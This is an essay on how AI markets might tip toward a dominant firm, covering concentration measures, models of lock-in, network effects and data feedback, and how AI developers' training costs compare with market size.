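# Concentration of Economic Power in AI and the Tipping of Markets

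## The argument and its terms

A market tips when a self-reinforcing process takes it from several rivals to one dominant firm or a very few. Some economists and AI researchers think that parts of the AI industry may tip, and that the winner would hold an unusual amount of power because AI may come to do a large share of the world's work. Others expect AI to remain an ordinary competitive industry, or expect courts and new entrants to end any monopoly eventually. The dispute draws on industrial economics, antitrust law and a newer literature on the risks of advanced AI, and its participants often mean different things by "power".

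The economic version of the argument dates from *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings Institution working paper by Vipra and Korinek (2023). They studied foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. They concluded that the most capable of these models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Training such a model costs a lot but running it costs little, so the average cost falls as use grows. And because one model can serve so many industries, its makers might eventually "compete for the entire economy".

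In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 held a clear technical lead. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that by November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that outranked the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and that competition was fierce, though OpenAI still led in users and revenue. They kept their earlier warning but presented it as a future risk, because rising costs and feedback loops could still tip the market. If AI systems came to match people at all cognitive work, they wrote, concentration would probably bring "unprecedented accumulation of power" to whoever controlled those systems.

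Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI reached a similar worry by thinking about power. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar argues that if AI systems replace most human labour, whoever controls the best systems can get large things done without winning the cooperation of large numbers of people. She describes three routes to that outcome: economic forces, the use of AI to seize existing institutions, and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. In her account, monopoly can contribute to the danger but isn't necessary for it.

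### The layers of the industry

The AI industry is a stack of markets. At the bottom, equipment makers build the machines that print circuits on silicon. Only one company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Chip companies design processors, and specialised plants manufacture them and package them with fast memory. Cloud companies fill data centres with the chips and rent out the computing power. Frontier developers are the companies that use this computing power to train foundation models at or near the highest capability of the day. Applications use a model for a particular purpose, such as drafting contracts or answering customers, and agents are applications that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Economists call the layers nearer the raw inputs "upstream" and those nearer the final user "downstream". Some companies work in several layers. Google, for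 example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains models and builds them into its office software.

One layer of the AI industry can tip while others stay competitive. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured every layer on the same scale and found modest concentration in models and clouds but severe concentration in chip equipment and packaging. A claim that "AI" is or is not becoming a monopoly should therefore specify the layer. A firm that dominates one layer can also extend its power to another. For instance, a cloud company that trains its own models could refuse computing power to rival developers, which economists call foreclosure.

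### Market, economic and political power

Market power is the ability to hold prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. Suppose a chip supplier charges $30,000 for a processor that costs $10,000 to make, and keeps its customers because their software runs on no other chip. The evidence of market power is that a rival with a better offer could not win those customers over. The mark-up alone would not prove it, since a firm with large research costs has to recover them.

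Economic power is control over resources and services that others depend on, whether or not it shows in prices. Akimitsu distinguishes this control from its effect on prices because an upstream input is often such a small part of the final cost that its price hardly matters, even though losing the input would matter enormously. If a refined mineral makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling the mineral's price makes the chip only 1% more expensive, but the chip can't be made if the refiner stops shipping. The refiner may therefore hold a great deal of economic power even if it has never raised its price.

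This kind of dependence also explains why having a second supplier in the market may help nobody. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a human-rights analysis of the European Union, describes the worst cases as those in which people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A worker whose employer has bought a system to monitor staff gains little from a competing system that the employer did not buy.

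Political power is the ability to shape decisions that bind everyone, such as laws, their enforcement and public spending. A developer exercises political power when it persuades a legislature to adopt a safety rule that only its own models can meet. Economists call this kind of influence regulatory capture, and Vipra and Korinek list it among the likely harms of a concentrated market.

These forms of power often occur separately. The only cement works in a remote district has market power but perhaps no influence on the national government, while farmers in many countries have plenty of influence but can't set prices. But one form can help a firm gain another. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose 2017 article Akimitsu cites, argued that market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market. Dependence can also weaken the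 state directly. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government with only one capable AI vendor has no leverage over it, because excluding that vendor would leave the government without a capable one.

### Measuring concentration

Antitrust authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It is the sum of the squared market shares of all firms in a market, with each share in per cent:

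HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four equal firms have 25% of the market each, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one firm has 80% and two others have 10% each, the index is 80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader accounts for 6,400 of those 6,600 points. The maximum is 10,000, when a single firm has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same value, which is about one and a half for the second market.

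According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, the American agencies regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Even a market of five equal firms, which scores 2,000, counts as highly concentrated. In such markets the agencies presume that a merger adding more than 100 points is likely to enhance market power. If the two small firms in the second example merged, the index would rise from 6,600 to 6,800 and the presumption would apply, even though the merged firm might compete with the leader more effectively than either did alone.

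The result depends heavily on what counts as one firm and one market. Korinek and Vipra reproduce an estimate that OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft 30%. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. The pair contributes 39² + 30² = 2,421 points if treated as two competitors and 69² = 4,761 if treated as one firm. Both treatments are defensible, since the companies shared a technology but competed for customers.

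A high score on the index does not establish market power either. Akimitsu summarises warnings from several economists, including Carl Shapiro, who noted that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers from less efficient ones. In a contestable market, where the threat of entry disciplines even a sole supplier, prices could be competitive at a score of 10,000. A high score is a reason to look more closely at a market, but the index does not measure political influence.

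### The five premises

The worry about AI and concentrated power, set out in full, rests on five claims.

1. Important AI markets have increasing returns: a product becomes better or cheaper to supply as more of it is sold or used.
2. Increasing returns can carry a market to one firm or a very few.
3. The result cannot later be undone at acceptable cost.
4. A dominant supplier of AI would hold economic power beyond that of past monopolies.
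5. Such power can become political power faster than institutions can check it.

The first premise is the best supported, at least when the increasing returns come from spreading the cost of training over more customers. If training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $10, the average cost per customer is $1,010 with a million customers and $20 with a hundred million. Korinek and Vipra add other sources of increasing returns, including a loop in which a developer's better models speed up its research on the next ones.

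It does not follow that one firm must win. Returns can increase up to a point and then flatten, and a growing market can make room for more firms even as the cost of entry rises. Korinek and Vipra themselves say it is unclear whether the investment a frontier model requires will grow faster than the profits firms expect from it. Large customers can also intervene. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* interprets one government's exclusion of the developer Anthropic, alongside an agreement with OpenAI, as a deliberate effort to keep several vendors competing. That interpretation is open to question, but a buyer as large as a state has an interest in preventing the second premise from coming true.

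The third premise concerns what happens after a market has tipped, and writers on AI risk sometimes assert it with great confidence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the concentration of power through AI infrastructure "nearly impossible to reverse once established", citing the cost of frontier training and an oligopoly of five companies. High costs and a short list of developers are evidence for the first two premises, but they don't establish whether a court could break up a dominant firm, a regulator could force it to share data, or a new technique could make its advantage worthless. The words "acceptable cost" also matter, because a government can nearly always undo a monopoly if it will put up with enough disruption, and the disruption grows with the number of hospitals, banks and ministries that run on the monopolist's product.

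Much of the fourth premise is a forecast about technology. A monopoly in oil or telephones controlled one input to other people's work, but a monopoly in AI that could do any cognitive task would control a substitute for the workers. In that case, Korinek and Vipra write, the market for foundation models would be the entire economy. By comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output. Korinek and Vipra also report the opposite forecast, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 estimated the effect of generative AI on growth at only 0.07% a year over the coming decade. If he is right, concentration in AI will matter little to the economy.

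The fifth premise is that AI could outpace democratic checks on economic power. Firms have always turned money into influence, and democracies push back slowly, through elections, courts, the press and new laws. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could move too fast for election cycles to matter much. It could also make governments less dependent on their citizens for revenue, if taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on people's work.

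One can accept some of these premises and reject others. Someone may grant the first two and expect a dominant AI company within a few years, but reject the third because they think antitrust law or the next technical shift will bring the company down. Someone else may accept the first four and trust the state to cope. Vipra and Korinek recommended that governments regulate the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and access, which only makes sense if a government can still impose its rules on them. Someone may also fear the outcome in the fifth premise without accepting the second, since a head of state who commanded an army of AI systems would not need any market share. In the fictional scenario that 80,000 Hours uses as an illustration, two American AI companies and several foreign competitors are still in business while decisions pass to a small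 council of officials and executives.

The full argument is less likely to hold than any one of its premises. A reader who gives the first premise a probability of 80%, and each later one 80% on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%. That figure covers only the route through a tipped market, so it understates the total chance of dangerous political power. Good evidence against tipping would remove that route but leave the others unaffected.

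### Societal and catastrophic risk

Even people who accept the whole argument may disagree about how bad the outcome would be. A societal risk is a risk of serious and perhaps lasting damage to a society that keeps some means of repairing it. Lasting inequality and weakened democracy are examples. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 international experts, similarly defines "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits" as AI concentrating power and resources in certain groups, especially those with access to powerful systems, and inequality growing. One expert feared that the wealth would spill over into physical assets and price out everyone at the lower end of the market. That would be a grave harm, but a later government could tax the wealth or build houses.

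In this report, a catastrophic risk is a risk of permanently losing control over the future. In the extreme case, a few people hold power over society that nobody else can check or take back. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons why AI could make such rule more durable than any earlier tyranny. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if machines did the work and the fighting. AI systems could carry on a dictator's aims indefinitely after the dictator died. And a single power that dominated the world would face no foreign enemy.

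Those reasons apply to a world that has already reached the extreme, and an argument for catastrophe must also explain how the world would get there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how civilisation might fail, states that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that a pathway to it must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The third premise does not explain this, because it concerns a market. A monopolist could overcharge its customers for fifty years under a functioning parliament, and the risk would still be societal. The loss would be catastrophic in this sense if no election, court, strike or foreign rival could remove the people in charge, even if they made everyone rich.

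## How a market tips toward one firm

Increasing returns give the larger firm an advantage, but that advantage does not always grow until its rivals disappear. In most industries, other forces limit it. A popular restaurant fills up, a growing mine has to dig poorer ore, and some customers go elsewhere. A market tips toward one firm only when these forces are too weak to offset the advantage of size.

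Much of the theory began with network effects. Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) analysed products that become more useful to each user as more people use them. The effect is direct when users want to reach one another, as with telephones. It is indirect when having many users attracts something else that users want, as when a games console's many owners attract studios to make games for it. By raising what customers will pay, network effects can give the leading firm an advantage that grows with its lead. Economies of scale can do the same by lowering the cost of supplying each customer.

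### A model of chance and lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, asked which of two technologies wins when both improve with use. He began with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't mind whether they keep left or right as long as others do the same. At first they choose more or less at random, but once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it. An observer who knew every driver's preferences still couldn't predict which side would win, because a small event, such as a dog running into the road at the right moment, might decide it.

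In his formal model, buyers arrive one at a time, choose technology A or technology B, and keep it. Half of them have a taste for A and half for B, and they arrive in random order. Every purchase improves the version on sale to the next buyer, who therefore weighs her own taste against the number of people who have chosen each technology so far. Suppose that her favourite is worth 4 more to her than the alternative when nobody has bought either, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.3 to a technology's value. Writing nA and nB for the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

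| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 4 + 0.3 × nA | 0.3 × nB |
| Prefers B | 0.3 × nA | 4 + 0.3 × nB |

A buyer who prefers B will nevertheless choose A if 0.3 × nA is greater than 4 + 0.3 × nB. Rearranging gives

nA − nB > 4 / 0.3 ≈ 13.3

Adopters come in whole numbers, so a buyer who prefers B switches to A once A is 14 adopters ahead. From then on, both kinds of buyer choose A, so its lead keeps growing and B never sells again. By symmetry, B takes the market if it gets 14 ahead first. In general, the critical lead is the preference gap divided by the gain per adopter.

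Until one technology reaches that lead, all buyers follow their own tastes, and the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Mathematicians call this a random walk. The leads of +14 and −14 are absorbing barriers, because a walk that reaches either one never comes back. Let p(x) be the chance that A wins when its lead is x. The next buyer moves the lead to x + 1 or x − 1 with equal chance, so p(x) must be the average of p(x + 1) and p(x − 1). Only a straight line has that property at every point. Since p is 0 at −14 and 1 at +14,

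p(x) = (x + 14) / 28

With no lead, each technology has a 50% chance. A lead of 7 gives A a 75% chance.

By similar reasoning, the market locks after an average of (14 − x)(14 + x) further buyers, or 196 from an even start. If the lead reaches 14 at exactly that count, A has 105 adopters and B has 91, so A's share is only about 54%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would then be about 5,026, barely above the 5,000 points of two equal firms, even though the market would already be locked. A's share would reach 90% only after another 714 buyers, all choosing A. A large share can also make a market look locked when it isn't. If nine of the first ten buyers happen to choose A, it has 90% of the market but a lead of only 8, and B still has a 21% chance of winning.

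In Arthur's model, knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win, because small accidents of timing can decide it. The winner may be the worse technology in the long run, because early buyers have no reason to try one that would improve faster if more people used it. Once the market has locked in to one technology, a small tax or subsidy no longer changes anyone's choice, and the subsidy needed to get buyers to switch grows with every sale. None of this happens when returns diminish. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so buyers turn to the less-used alternative, and in Arthur's symmetrical set-up the market settles at an even split.

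Chance matters much less when most buyers prefer the same technology. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix, gives a formula for this case. In the example, it implies that from an even start, A wins about 94% of the time if 55% of buyers prefer it, and more than 99% of the time if 60% do. The market still tips, but observers could forecast the winner, which would usually be the technology most buyers preferred.

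Arthur also deliberately left firms out of the model. In it, anyone can supply either technology, and nobody can cut prices or sign exclusive contracts. Technology A can therefore take the whole market while dozens of competing companies sell it, as happened with the petrol car. The market gets locked in to one firm only if that firm owns whatever improves with use.

### Data that makes improvement cheaper

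User data is something a firm can own. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, modelled two companies that offer a service such as a search engine and earn money in proportion to their users. Users choose by quality. If D is a firm's share of users and Δ is its lead in quality, then

D = (1 + Δ) / 2

so the firms share the market equally when Δ is 0, and one firm has every user once it leads by 1 or more. The firms take turns to invest. Raising quality by an amount x costs

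γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is now the firm's share of users in the previous period. The first term is the ordinary cost of research, and γ measures how difficult the research is. The second term is a surcharge for lacking data, and α measures how much the data matters. A firm that served every user pays no surcharge.

If γ = 1, α = 0.4 and one firm has 75% of the users, the leader pays 0.125 for research and a surcharge of 0.05 to raise its quality by 0.5, or 0.175 in all. For the same improvement, its rival pays 0.125 for research and a surcharge of 0.15, or 0.275 in all, which is 57% more. If the rival improves more slowly as a result, it loses users and its surcharge rises.

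Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that a small extra advantage at the start grows by at least a fixed proportion as the rounds go by. Almost any initial difference therefore ends in dominance, because both firms can keep users throughout only if their starting qualities are very finely balanced, and the balance must be finer the more rounds they play. Both firms have users when the quality gap is between −1 and 1, a range of width 2. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, their formula implies that neither firm ever takes the whole market only if the starting gap falls within an interval less than 0.13 wide over 30 rounds, or about 6.5% of that range, and less than 0.0003 wide over 100.

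What happens next depends on how much the firms care about future profits. If they care only about the present, the weaker firm keeps making small improvements to win a few users on its turn, and the leader offsets these improvements on the next turn. If they care somewhat more about the future, the leader usually pushes its advantage until investing is unprofitable for the rival, and then both stop investing. The rival knows that the leader can match any improvement more cheaply, and the leader knows that the rival knows this, so the leader can collect the monopoly profit without improving anything. It still gathers data from every user, but the data now serves to deter entry. If the service is free, the harm to users would be that it stops improving.

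The result that the leader stops investing altogether seems too extreme. Prüfer and Schottmüller relax it in an extension where quality decays because users' interests change, and the leader keeps investing at a low level. Decay also works against tipping, since the firm with higher quality loses more of it each period. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, their proof of tipping holds only if quality falls by less than about 9.5% per period.

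A newcomer has no data and so pays the full surcharge. If its technology is no better than the incumbent's, it needs more than half of the market immediately after launch, or the market will tip back. A newcomer with better technology needs a smaller share, but it may still expect to lose and so never enter. The incumbent may instead buy the newcomer and combine the new technology with its own data. That avoids wasting the technology, but it leaves users with one supplier that is under no pressure to improve.

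Dominance can also spread from one market to another, which Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect. They consider two markets connected when data from one makes it cheaper to improve a product in the other. Before Google introduced Google Maps, its search engine had received a vast number of questions about places, while publishers of paper maps had no comparable record of what travellers wanted to know. A company that dominates one market can enter a connected one with a cost advantage, as long as entry isn't prohibitively expensive. The users it gains there may then provide data that helps it in the first market, and either market may be connected to a third.

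If the firms share their data, a lead today no longer makes tomorrow's improvement cheaper. Each firm receives anonymised data on all users, so neither pays the surcharge, and an improvement costs γx²/2 whatever the firm's market share. Prüfer and Schottmüller don't claim that sharing always benefits society, because two firms that stay in business pay for two research programmes. Their simulations suggest that sharing does more good than harm when data matters a great deal. Whether a regulator could enforce data sharing is a separate legal question.

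The evidence that data matters this much is weaker than the mathematics. Prüfer and Schottmüller discuss a 2014 study by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, which found that search results did not become measurably less accurate when search engines kept their records for a shorter time. They reply that the policy change made individual users harder to identify but did not reduce the total number of recorded clicks, which is what matters in their model. That is a fair answer, but it does not show that more clicks would keep improving results at the scale of a large search engine.

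### Expectations and the market for game consoles

Buyers in Arthur's model look only at past sales, and users in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model pick whatever is best today, but a person choosing a video player has reason to look ahead. According to Chicago Booth's *Tipping the Balance*, many people put off buying a high-definition disc player while two formats, Blu-ray and HD-DVD, competed for the support of film studios. The contest ended in early 2008, when Warner Bros. announced it would stop releasing films on HD-DVD. HD-DVD players still worked, but their owners could no longer expect new films.

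Katz and Shapiro (1994), in *Systems Competition and Network Effects*, centre their account of products that people use together, such as hardware and software, on buyers' expectations about what others will buy. These products become more valuable as they become more popular, so buyers benefit from choosing the one they expect others to choose. If buyers expect a product to win, their choices can therefore make it win. Even when two products are identical, everyone may end up choosing the same one because they expected others to choose it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, likewise concluded that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in more likely.

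Tipping of this kind can be good for users. The island's drivers are all safer when everyone keeps to the same side. Lee (2008), in *Discussion*, observes that in the simplest networks, where a product has no value apart from its other users, users have usually failed to coordinate if the market doesn't tip. But most products have some value of their own, so a single standard deprives some people of the one they would have preferred.

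In *Tipping and Concentration in Markets with Indirect Network Effects* (2007), Dubé, Hitsch and Chintagunta tried to measure how much network effects alone concentrate a market. Because a large share may also come from lower costs or a better product, they compared the leader's expected share with what its share would have been with weaker network effects. They had to simulate the market with weaker network effects because nobody can observe it.

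Dubé and colleagues studied the 1990s contest between Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64. Sony charged game publishers $9 for each copy sold, half of what Nintendo charged, and encouraged them to produce as many games as possible. Chicago Booth reports that in June 1997 the PlayStation had 285 games and the Nintendo 64 had 17. Nintendo's advantage was that its console cost about $122 to make, compared with $147 for Sony's. The researchers used sales data to estimate how much buyers valued a wider choice of games. They then simulated the first 25 months of competition with that preference set at several strengths, running 5,000 simulations for each.

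Dubé and colleagues simulated competition between Sony's and Nintendo's game consoles. When buyers cared about the choice of games only a quarter to three quarters as much as the data indicated, the leading console averaged 55% to 59% of the market, and Nintendo won every time. At the full estimated strength, the leader's average share was 83%, and Sony led in 84% of the simulations. Network effects added at least 23 percentage points to concentration and changed the likely winner. Even when both consoles had identical costs and appeal, the leader's average share rose from 50% with weak network effects to 83% with strong ones.

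The sudden jump suggests that tipping has a threshold, so a moderate change in what buyers want can turn a shared market into a dominated one. But the result depends on how patient buyers are. Dubé and colleagues assumed that buyers valued a benefit one month away at 90% of the same benefit today. When they lowered this figure to 80% and re-estimated everything else, the market no longer tipped. They could not determine from the sales data which figure was right, so the 23-point estimate holds only if buyers were as patient as they first assumed. They also warned against reading the simulations as a history of the industry, because they had left out falling production costs and lasting differences between customers.

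The wider history of consoles suggests that such victories may not last. Nintendo once dominated video games but lost that position (Liu, 2014). A market may tip within one generation of products and open up again at the next, when buyers need new hardware anyway.

### What prevents tipping

Varied tastes are the simplest obstacle to tipping. If the preference gap in Arthur's example were 8 instead of 4, a technology would need a lead of 27 buyers to attract the other side's supporters, and the market would lock in after an average of 729 buyers. In Arthur's historical example, two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but worked well only with a narrow range of cotton grades. The mule could handle many grades, so manufacturers with different supplies of raw cotton had good reason to buy different machines.

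Strong tastes can prevent tipping if returns level off, but they only slow it if returns keep increasing indefinitely. Suppose that a technology in Arthur's example stops improving after its first ten adopters. Popularity can then give it an advantage of at most 10 × 0.3 = 3, which never outweighs a preference worth 4, so the two technologies share the market indefinitely. If improvement stops only after twenty adopters, popularity can be worth up to 6, and the market can lock in to one technology while the other has six adopters or fewer. Once the weaker technology has seven, the leader's advantage from popularity is at most 3.9, and nobody switches. A new product in such a market is therefore vulnerable only for a short time after it launches.

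Network effects can weaken with size too. Gandal's survey of the field gives a typical formula, in which the value of joining a network is its stand-alone benefit plus the number of users raised to a power b between 0 and 1. If b is one half, a lead of 100 users is worth 4.1 when the networks have 200 and 100 users, but only 0.5 when they have 10,100 and 10,000.

Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan reached a related conclusion about learning curves in a 1994 model that Prüfer and Schottmüller summarise. A manufacturer's costs fall with experience until they reach a minimum. The leader reaches that minimum first, but the follower eventually reaches it too, because some customers prefer its product so strongly that it always sells something. From then on the two compete on equal terms. If no customer preferred the follower's product strongly enough to pay its higher price, the follower would stop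 selling, stop learning, and never catch up. The model leaves out large fixed costs, which might bankrupt a small firm before it finished learning.

A ceiling on quality has the same effect in markets where data drives improvement. Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that their result depends on there being no such ceiling. If a search engine could answer a query perfectly, the leader would have nothing left to improve, and a rival with enough loyal users would gradually catch up. Only the quality that users can perceive matters, so once they stop noticing improvements, the leader's cheaper research stops winning customers, even if engineers can still measure progress.

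Multi-homing, the use of several competing suppliers at once, lets a customer join the larger network without leaving the smaller one. Dubé and colleagues assumed that each household bought only one console, which was reasonable for the 1990s but less so later, when manufacturers aimed their consoles at different kinds of player. Suppliers can also multi-home, as did the publishers Corts and Lederman studied, who released the same game on several consoles. Such a publisher counts the owners of all those consoles as potential customers, so each console sold can encourage the production of games that also run on rival consoles. The whole industry then shares part of the network effect, and the leader gains less from its size.

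Switching costs can make a market more or less likely to tip toward the leading firm. Chen (2010), in *Switching Costs and Dynamic Price Competition in Network Industries*, separates two effects. When customers find it hard to leave, a firm's lead lasts longer, which encourages tipping. But the larger firm is also tempted to charge these customers more and compete less for new ones, so a smaller firm can grow. Chen finds that, in a market of fixed size, the first effect is stronger when switching costs are low, and the second is stronger when they are high. A regulator who only partly reduced very high switching costs could therefore make tipping more likely.

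### Natural monopoly, merit and exclusion

A market can end up with one firm without having tipped, most clearly in a natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the whole market at a lower cost than two. Two sets of water pipes under every street would cost far more than one, even if no company had ever had an early lead. A market may also tip when two firms could serve it just as cheaply as one. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, neither of the two firms has any fixed costs, and one firm still wins.

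Data makes it hard to tell whether a market is a natural monopoly. With γ = 1 and α = 0.4, a single firm with all the users can raise quality by 0.5 at a cost of 0.125. Two firms with half the users each would spend 0.225 apiece, or 0.45 in total, for the same improvement in both products. Much of this extra cost arises because each firm keeps its data to itself. If they shared data, the total would fall to 0.25, which is still twice what one firm would spend because two teams would be doing the same research. The second team is not a waste in this model, because the first would not do the work without a rival.

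Winning by merit means winning because customers would choose the product even if its popularity brought them no benefit. Arthur's example of the car is hard to judge by this standard. In the 1890s steam, electricity and petrol competed to power cars, and between 1896 and 1898 one or two petrol designs appeared that were better than the steam cars of the day. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds adopted petrol, and its small lead proved impossible to overcome. Buyers at the time therefore chose the better car. But Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that a steam engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one with no higher fuel cost. If so, petrol's later superiority came partly from the decades of engineering that its early success attracted. Arthur advises caution about such engineering claims, since nobody built a steam industry of comparable size to test them.

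The console study likewise leaves unclear how much of Sony's success was due to merit. Sony obtained a large choice of games by offering publishers better terms, and buyers valued that choice, so it was a merit in the ordinary sense. But in the simulations, the choice of games decided the contest only when network effects were strong. When they were weaker, Nintendo's cheaper console won.

A market can tip toward one firm without exclusion. Exclusion means that a firm takes customers or supplies from its rivals by some means other than a better offer, for instance by forbidding a game publisher to write for another console. Prüfer and Schottmüller assume no abuse, and they expect that a ban on tying, the practice of selling one product only together with another, would not stop a data-driven market from tipping.

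Selling below cost is hard to judge in a market that may tip. In simulations by Dubé and colleagues, firms facing strong network effects priced their first consoles below the cost of making them, to build up users who would attract more games. Buyers gained from the low prices, and both companies used them, so the tactic looks like vigorous competition. But a company that wanted to bankrupt its rival and then raise prices would behave the same way at first. One could ask whether the early loss would be worth taking even if the rival stayed in business. That question separates investment from predation fairly well in an ordinary market, but it works badly in one that is about to tip, because much of the value of winning early customers there comes from the rival fading away.

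## Which forces toward a single winner are present in AI

Internet platforms such as search engines and social networks competed at a loss for years before one or two survivors in each market began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute that pattern to four forces, each a form of increasing returns: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops, and user inertia. They look for the same forces in foundation models. They also consider the intelligence feedback loop and vertical integration, in which one company works in several layers of the industry. Company accounts and customers' behaviour now give some evidence on all of these except the intelligence feedback loop, which depends on how AI research works.

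### Training costs and the size of the market

A foundation model costs far more to train than to run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. Adapting a model to a new use also costs far less than training it, so a developer can spread the training cost over many industries, an advantage economists call economies of scope.

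A textbook model of entry shows how such costs limit the number of firms. Suppose that N identical firms each decide how much to sell, and that every extra unit sold lowers the market price by 1. Let a be the price at which nobody would buy and c the cost of serving one more customer. In equilibrium each firm sells (a − c)/(N + 1) units and earns a margin of (a − c)/(N + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives its profit before training costs:

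S / (N + 1)², where S = (a − c)²

S measures the size of the market. If training costs F, firms keep entering as long as this profit covers F, so the market supports the largest whole number N that satisfies

N ≤ √(S/F) − 1

| Market size S | Training cost F | Firms supported | Each firm's profit before F | Profit if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
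| 400 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 12 | 1 | 25 | 11.1 |

If training costs quadruple, a market that had room for nine firms has room for only four. If the market also quadruples, there is room for nine again. For the number to fall from nine to one, training costs must rise more than elevenfold relative to the market. The number of firms therefore depends on whether training costs or the market grows faster. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra reported that spending on computing power for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year over the previous 15 years.

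Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published more recent figures as it prepared to go public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, 3.8 times as much as a year earlier. If S had grown in line with Anthropic's revenue and F in line with this spending, a market that had room for four firms would now have room for eight.

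That calculation probably overstates how competitive the market is. Some of Anthropic's new revenue may have come from customers who left other developers, which would not make the market larger. The computing bill also combines training with serving customers, and only training is a fixed cost.

The generative AI market as a whole has probably grown as fast as training costs so far. Korinek and Vipra estimate that the entire market was worth $3 billion in 2023. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), an annual rate of about $67 billion, or 22 times the 2023 market. If spending on frontier training had kept growing 3.1-fold a year, it would be about 30 times its 2023 level. Sales by OpenAI, Google and other companies probably make up the difference.

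It may not keep doing so. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140% in the second quarter of 2026 and 45% in the third. Growth of 45% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but the company told investors to expect slower growth, possibly much slower. Its costs are harder to reduce. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has signed $417 billion of computing agreements since the end of 2025, some lasting 20 years, and must make many of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Mowshowitz puts its total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that planning for tenfold annual growth and getting fivefold would bankrupt the company. In the model, a disappointing year would hold S down while F stayed high, and some firms would have to leave the market.

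The entry model also assumes fairly mild competition. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra observed that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, sellers of interchangeable products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of serving one more customer. Nobody can then recover the cost of training, so all but one eventually leave the market. A price war may therefore lead to concentration.

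By the second quarter of 2026, at least one developer's customers were paying more than its running costs. Anthropic made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion. In 2025, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion against costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

Developers also choose how much to spend on training. If each raises its spending in proportion to the size of the market, for fear of falling behind, F rises in proportion to S and the number of firms stays the same. But some companies don't need to recover F from AI. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta gave away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. Wealthy owners can also fund new entrants. Elon Musk's company xAI had a model among the top three on a popular leaderboard within 17 months of its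 founding. Such companies can keep more firms in the market than the entry model predicts, for as long as their owners are willing to pay.

### Network effects and user data

Korinek and Vipra consider network effects much smaller for foundation models than for social networks or marketplaces, because a chatbot can work as well with one user as with a hundred million.

Network effects could become stronger if AI agents start to do people's shopping. An agent with many users would attract sellers, and a wide choice of sellers would attract more users. The economic consultancy Fideres adds that a dominant agent might protect its position with price-parity clauses, which forbid a seller to charge less elsewhere. If the leading agent took a 10% commission and a newcomer took 5%, a seller could offer lower prices through the newcomer. The clause would prevent this, so the newcomer would lose its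 best way to attract shoppers. Fideres acknowledges that nobody yet knows how agents would impose such clauses.

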